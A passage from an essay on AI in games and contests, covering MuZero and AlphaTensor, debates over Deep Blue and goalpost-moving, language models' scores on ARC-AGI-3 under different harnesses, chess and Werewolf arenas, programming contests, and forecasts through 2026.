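DeepMind's programs became more general in a different way. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, and in 2019 its successor, MuZero, also learned the 57 standard Atari games. AlphaZero used the exact rules to look ahead, whereas MuZero learned to predict the rewards and the best moves that would follow from its actions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record for the average Atari score, though it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge.

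DeepMind did not design MuZero's method for a single game, so its success is good evidence that the method is general. The trained programs were still narrow, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that played chess could not play Go. Brundage drew this distinction in 2016, when he wrote that researchers had mostly demonstrated general approaches for building narrow systems, and that success at this did not imply much progress towards general systems. A general system would have to use what it had learned in one task to do another, and he thought there had not yet been a breakthrough in that kind of learning comparable to AlphaGo.

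Brundage also doubted that AlphaGo's method was as general as its makers suggested. Researchers who knew Go well had developed AlphaGo's networks and training while working on Go. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari program to Go and got the same result. MuZero later came close to this standard, since it used one design for both Atari games and Go.

The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that AlphaZero had learned from a blank slate. According to Canaan and colleagues, he argued that people had supplied both the rules and the idea of tree search, and that the program could not adapt to a variation of a game without more training. MuZero weakens the objection about rules, but its designers still supplied the tree search. A human chess player told that pawns may now move backwards would play badly at first, but would understand the change immediately.

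### Two methods that spread beyond their games

Shannon had hoped that chess would lead to methods for more important problems. Wilkins listed several ideas that had spread from chess to other parts of AI, and both he and Schaeffer mentioned iterative deepening. Schaul and colleagues were therefore too harsh when they answered "well, no" to the old argument that progress on chess would produce techniques for the real world.

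A chess program that uses iterative deepening searches one ply ahead, then starts again and searches two, then three, until its time runs out. It always has a move ready, and repeating the work costs surprisingly little. With b moves per position, the total is about

b / (b − 1)

times the cost of the deepest search alone. For chess, with 35 moves and no pruning, that is 35/34, or 3% extra.

In 1985 the computer scientist Richard Korf adapted the repeated, deepening search used in chess programs to problems without an opponent, such as the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. His program set a limit on the total of the moves made so far and a minimum estimate of the moves still needed, and raised the limit whenever it found no solution. The usual method ran out of memory because it stored every position it reached, but Korf's program stored only the current line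 of moves and found the shortest solutions to randomly shuffled puzzles. It did not use minimax or alpha-beta pruning, because both assume an opponent.

The combination of learned evaluation and search spread further. An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained by self-play. In the early 1990s it lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point, and it changed how experts play several opening rolls. Tesauro suggested robot control and financial trading as other uses. But according to Canaan and colleagues, he warned that, unlike backgammon, these lack plentiful data and a way to calculate what each action will lead to.

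Some mathematical problems have both. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices, or grids of numbers, takes eight multiplications by the school method, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. The board is a block of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a pattern that stands for one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce every number to zero in as few moves as possible.

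DeepMind's program for this game, AlphaTensor, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's core combination of a neural network, tree search and training on the program's own games. The game has only one player, so AlphaTensor could not play against a copy of itself. A turn could offer more than a trillion possible moves, so the network proposed a sample instead of rating them all. DeepMind also trained it on artificial problems made by adding up random patterns, so that the solutions were known in advance.

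Most of AlphaZero's method therefore carried over, but only after people had turned the problem into a game with exact rules and a score. It did not remain the best approach for long. In 2025 another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a 48-multiplication method that also works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve had language models rewrite computer code and kept the best versions, without using AlphaZero's tree search.

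### Moving the goalposts

After each win, some people conclude that the game never required intelligence, and others accuse them of changing the standard. IBM itself claimed on its website that Deep Blue did not use AI. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) called this claim inaccurate, an example of a widespread habit, and harmful to the field. Schaul and colleagues list arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as abilities that people stopped treating as signs of intelligence once machines excelled at them.

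Drew McDermott of Yale noticed the same rush to dismiss the result. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admits that he wrongly told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. According to Hoekenga, he was willing to call Deep Blue "a little bit intelligent".

Some of the people accused of moving the goalposts had never accepted chess as a test of having a mind. Gelernter, in *how hard is chess*, argued during the 1997 match that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. People need their minds to do arithmetic, he reasoned, but a calculator shows only that it can be done without one. He thought computers could probably fake any human behaviour eventually, but would still never have minds. Since no performance could change his view, he was not being inconsistent, but his argument also doesn't help in judging what a machine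 will be able to do.

Hofstadter changed his standard, and he had good grounds. After Deep Blue won a game in February 1996, he said he used to think chess required thought but now realised that it didn't, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He had predicted that a champion program would be able to discuss poetry, and Deep Blue could not. He gave up the belief that great chess takes general intelligence rather than credit the machine with abilities nobody had seen. He said that music and literature were different because they required a soul.

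Robert Levinson, who chaired the 1991 panel, described what chess machines lacked shortly before the 1997 rematch. In UC Santa Cruz's *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist*, he said that even a machine that beat the champion would be a long way from AI if it could not adapt or explain why it had won. His criticism is easier to trust because he made it before the result was known. His own program, Morph, learned chess from experience, but early versions beat only the occasional novice tournament player. Existing methods of this kind played much worse than brute force, which was a good reason to keep asking for machines that could adapt.

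Davis judged the machine less fairly. Writing between the two matches, he took Kasparov's 1996 win as proof that Hofstadter had been right about the importance of abstraction, since Kasparov had stepped back from the game and found the program's weaknesses. He added that the essential point would stand even if a later program won. But anyone who treats a human win as evidence for a theory should count a loss at least a little against it.

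Critics can legitimately replace a test when a machine passes it but lacks the wider abilities that people expected to come with passing. They should admit that the old test failed and name a new one that a machine could pass. Critics could fairly dismiss Deep Blue as narrow because it could do only one of the things on Kasparov's list. That objection would not apply to a single system that could play chess, discuss books and prove theorems, even if a separate narrow program had already done each of them.

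## Games and contests as tests of general-purpose models

General-purpose models are trained for many tasks instead of one game, so they are harder to dismiss as narrow than Deep Blue was. The best-known examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write essays, code and proofs, and can attempt almost any game described to them. But a language model needs other software to play a game, and the choice of software can greatly change its score.

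### From a position to a move

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To have it play chess, developers write a program, called a harness, that describes the position, prompts the model for a move, finds the move in the reply and plays it on the board, repeating these steps until the game ends. In a video game, the harness may send the model a screenshot and turn the reply into button presses.

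A model has no record of earlier turns unless the harness sends one, and in a long game the record can become too long for the model to take in. Some harnesses then cut off the oldest part or have the model summarize the record. Some also keep a map, search for routes, or let the model write and run its own programs. A game score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

### ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games

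Famous games are a poor test of whether a model can learn something new, because its training text includes so much about them. In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that no player had seen before. It is based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently one learns new skills.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which each position is a 64×64 grid whose cells can have any of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo an action or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later ones require the player to combine what earlier levels taught.

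The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Random play for up to a million steps had to fail on every level after the first.

Players need to finish levels efficiently to score well. At launch, the score for a level was

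(human's actions / model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 scored 25%, and one that needed 100 scored 1%, an example given in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. An overall score of 25% could mean that a model finished about a quarter of the levels efficiently, or that it finished all of them with twice as many actions as the human.

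The human in this formula was originally the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this made scores depend too much on one person's luck. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, an easier standard to meet. About 500 members of the public took the tests. Each game was solved by some of them, but that does not mean a typical person could solve them all.

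No leading model reached 1% at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by two models that spring. In one game, the player copies a picture by turning a container and pouring paint from it. Claude Opus 4.7 had found the keys for turning and pouring by its sixth action, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. In another game, GPT-5.5 wasted its actions because it mistook the puzzle for the arcade game Breakout.

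### The same model with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record when it gets long. The table shows some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

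| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum reasoning setting, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 percentage points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. The reasoning setting made a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra could usually work out the rules, and its main difficulty with the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out.

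*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had found in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's score of 38.3% on the public games was about three times the 13.3% that the official harness had produced. Press reports suggested a fivefold gain by comparing the 38.3% with an official score of 7.8%, which came from a different set of games.

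According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair because they are general features that any customer can use. He objected only to harnesses built for the benchmark. With a harness written for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Some custom harnesses are less tied to particular games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reached 99% with two Claude models that scored far lower without the harness. But they used the public games, which developers could study in advance, so a score on hidden games would be stronger evidence. The team also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept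 the better result.

### How far the autumn scores can be trusted

Scores rose very quickly in the second half of 2026. The table combines the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, the Standard-harness scores that ARC Prize published in September, and those that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date of result | Best listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
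| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 100% | 70.3% |

The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness. Several other companies were still far behind in the autumn. ARC Prize lists 10% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 6% for the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In a separate contest between open-source systems that could run offline, the winner scored 72.6%, according to Faisal.

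The best models now do better than ordinary people at these games. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The human reference includes only people who finished the level, so excluding those who gave up cannot explain the difference. The result is not clearly superhuman by the definition used for chess and Stratego, because the participants were not expert puzzle players and nobody has shown how the models compare with the best people.

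It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to other unfamiliar games. The individual test games were hidden, but developers had known the format and 25 public examples since March, so they could have trained models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 was far ahead of its rivals on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with two of them on Ning's test. It did very well at a puzzle with common rules, but worse than its predecessor when a puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect this pattern if training on similar puzzles had helped, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 that way.

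ARC Prize had already seen signs of such training on its older grid puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour, so its training data must have included a lot of material about the puzzles.

The jump since July is much too large for the easier human standard or the new harness alone to explain. On the Standard harness, the best score rose from 30% to 81% in less than four months. But ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

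### Chess, poker, Pokémon and NetHack

Models also play familiar games, usually against one another. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, launched Game Arena with a chess tournament. The models received the position as text and replied with a move. According to Chessdom, they had no tools, and nothing checked their moves for them. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament. The standard was low, and an announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said that models played "not very well atm".

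The permanent ranking uses many more games than the tournament. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between each pair of models, while the organisers' statement on Chessdom gives more than 40. If two models are equally strong and no games are drawn, the 95% range for their estimated Elo difference is about 110 points either way after 40 games and about 70 after 100. Either number of games is enough to detect a large improvement, but not to separate two models of similar strength.

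In February 2026 Game Arena added two games with hidden information: the party game Werewolf and heads-up no-limit hold'em, the form of poker that Libratus played. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves among them by talking, so the models have to lie well as werewolves and detect lies as villagers. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess and Werewolf rankings at the time. Because the models played one another, these rankings do not show whether any of them could beat a good human player.

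Completion times in Pokémon allow a rough comparison between models and people. Google's Gemini needed more than 813 hours to finish Pokémon Blue in one early attempt, according to PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed*, whereas a person usually needs a few dozen. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a later version, Pokémon FireRed. But finishing is a weak test of skill, because a player who loses a battle can try again and guides to every part of the game are on the internet. Models also use different harnesses, which makes their times hard to compare.

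NetHack is much less forgiving, because death ends the game. BALROG, a benchmark released in November 2024, measures how far models get in six games, from simple grid puzzles to NetHack. The best models at the time made about a third of the possible progress on average, but less than 2% in NetHack. Several did worse when given images as well as text. Those models are now two years old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

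### Why a free engine is still better at chess

By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. Yet a free chess engine such as Stockfish would have easily beaten any language model playing without tools. This is less surprising if chess mostly measures search rather than general intelligence.

A language model that analyses a position in words can examine only a tiny fraction of the positions Stockfish does, so it has to rely mainly on recognising good moves. That is a serious handicap, as AlphaGo Zero showed in Go by playing much worse without search. Chess also punishes a single oversight, because a player who loses a queen can't go back and repair the mistake as someone writing a proof can.

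Developers also have little reason to close the gap. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Chess meets both conditions, so a company could probably train a general-purpose model to play far better than it does now. But customers pay for code and research, and anyone who wants the best chess move can use Stockfish. A model that can use a computer can also use Stockfish, although the engine would then be choosing the moves.

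Kelly reports that the models improved significantly at chess between the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 generations. That probably narrowed the gap to strong human players, but a rating against other models does not show by how much. The gap to Stockfish will probably remain large as long as the rules forbid tools, because a model that writes out its reasoning cannot search as many positions as Stockfish.

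### Programming contests

In programming contests, a model can write a program to do the calculation. Contestants write programs to solve set problems within a time limit, and a judge runs the programs to see whether they work. Like chess tournaments, these contests have public results and well-known human champions. Over about two years, OpenAI's systems went from placing in the middle of the field at a contest for school students to beating the best adult competitors.

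| Year | Contest | Result of OpenAI's system |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | International Olympiad in Informatics | 49th percentile |
| 2025 | AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division | Second place |
| 2025 | International Olympiad in Informatics | 98th percentile |
| 2025 | ICPC World Finals, for university teams | All 12 problems, enough for first place |
| 2026 | AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division | First place |
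| 2026 | AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division | First place, by 8,300 points to 4,300 |

AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to its finals in Japan each year. In the heuristic division, they write programs that do as well as possible on an open-ended task. In 2025 OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) overtook it. "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)" he wrote afterwards. The algorithm division requires exact, efficient solutions to mathematical problems, and OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in it, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

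For the July 2026 contest, the organisers chose a heuristic problem that they expected to suit people. OpenAI's system won anyway, and Psyho guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division the next day, the system solved all five problems in seven hours, while no human solved more than three.

Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works at OpenAI, had expected the system to solve every problem. It had usually finished earlier contests in under an hour. But he said two of the problems were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and the system failed for hours to solve either. He also said it could not have solved most of the set six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder* (2026). The human side had not given up before the contest, since there was a prize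 of 600,000 yen for anyone who beat the AI and finished first.

Two contests are a small sample, and the sides did not have equal resources. OpenAI sponsored the event, and its harness let the model use extra computing power during the contest. But the winning margin was nearly as large as the runner-up's whole score, so luck is unlikely to explain the win. The model was general-purpose. Minaiev described it as comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public that week, and the company says it did not train its systems specially for each contest.

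Models got better at programming contests much faster than earlier programs got better at board games. Chess programs took thirty years to go from an average tournament player's rating to a match win over the champion. Models progressed faster partly because the contests test the kind of work that AI companies most want to improve. Better programming is worth a great deal of money, and a program either passes the judge's tests or fails them, which gives models the exact feedback they need in training.

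### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Few people have made precise public forecasts about games since 2025, and the tests have changed so quickly that some of those forecasts were settled within months. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that AI would need many more actions than a person even in the games it solved. That prediction had proved wrong by September. ARC Prize now says that the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they work it out, to play about as efficiently as people.

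The blogger Alberto made a better forecast by extending a trend line. He noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July 2026 that OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 0.43% to 7.8% in three months. He wrote that if one extended the line "the way the AI guys like to do", models would saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% less than two months later. But the best score with the Standard harness was still 81% in early December, so the forecast came true only for models that could use their makers' memory features.

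The result also depended on whether he assumed linear or exponential growth. A straight line through the two scores rises by about 7 percentage points every three months and reaches about 22% by the end of the year. If the score instead multiplies by 18 every three months, as it had just done, it passes 100% by October. Two data points were not enough to determine which was right.

The most famous recent forecast came from Elon Musk and will probably never be properly tested. On 25 November 2025, he proposed that xAI's planned model Grok 5 should play the best human team at League of Legends, a five-a-side video game, in 2026. He set two conditions, which GameRevolution quotes. The model could see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and it could not react or click faster than a person. These rules would have removed most of the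 advantages that players complained about in AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota 2 programs.

The reigning world champions, T1, accepted. Sheep Esports (2025) reports that a former professional, Yiliang Peng, promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok. T1's star, Lee Sang-hyeok, known as Faker, said in December that chess might have fallen to AI but that he believed his team could win, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*. Business Insider's sources said that in late 2025 xAI had a team that worked only on teaching Grok the game.

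By April 2026 nobody had set a date for the match. In November, according to International Business Times UK, Musk was still predicting what Grok 5 would achieve in two or three months. The match is therefore very unlikely to happen in 2026. If it does not, Musk will have missed his target date, but Faker's prediction will remain untested.
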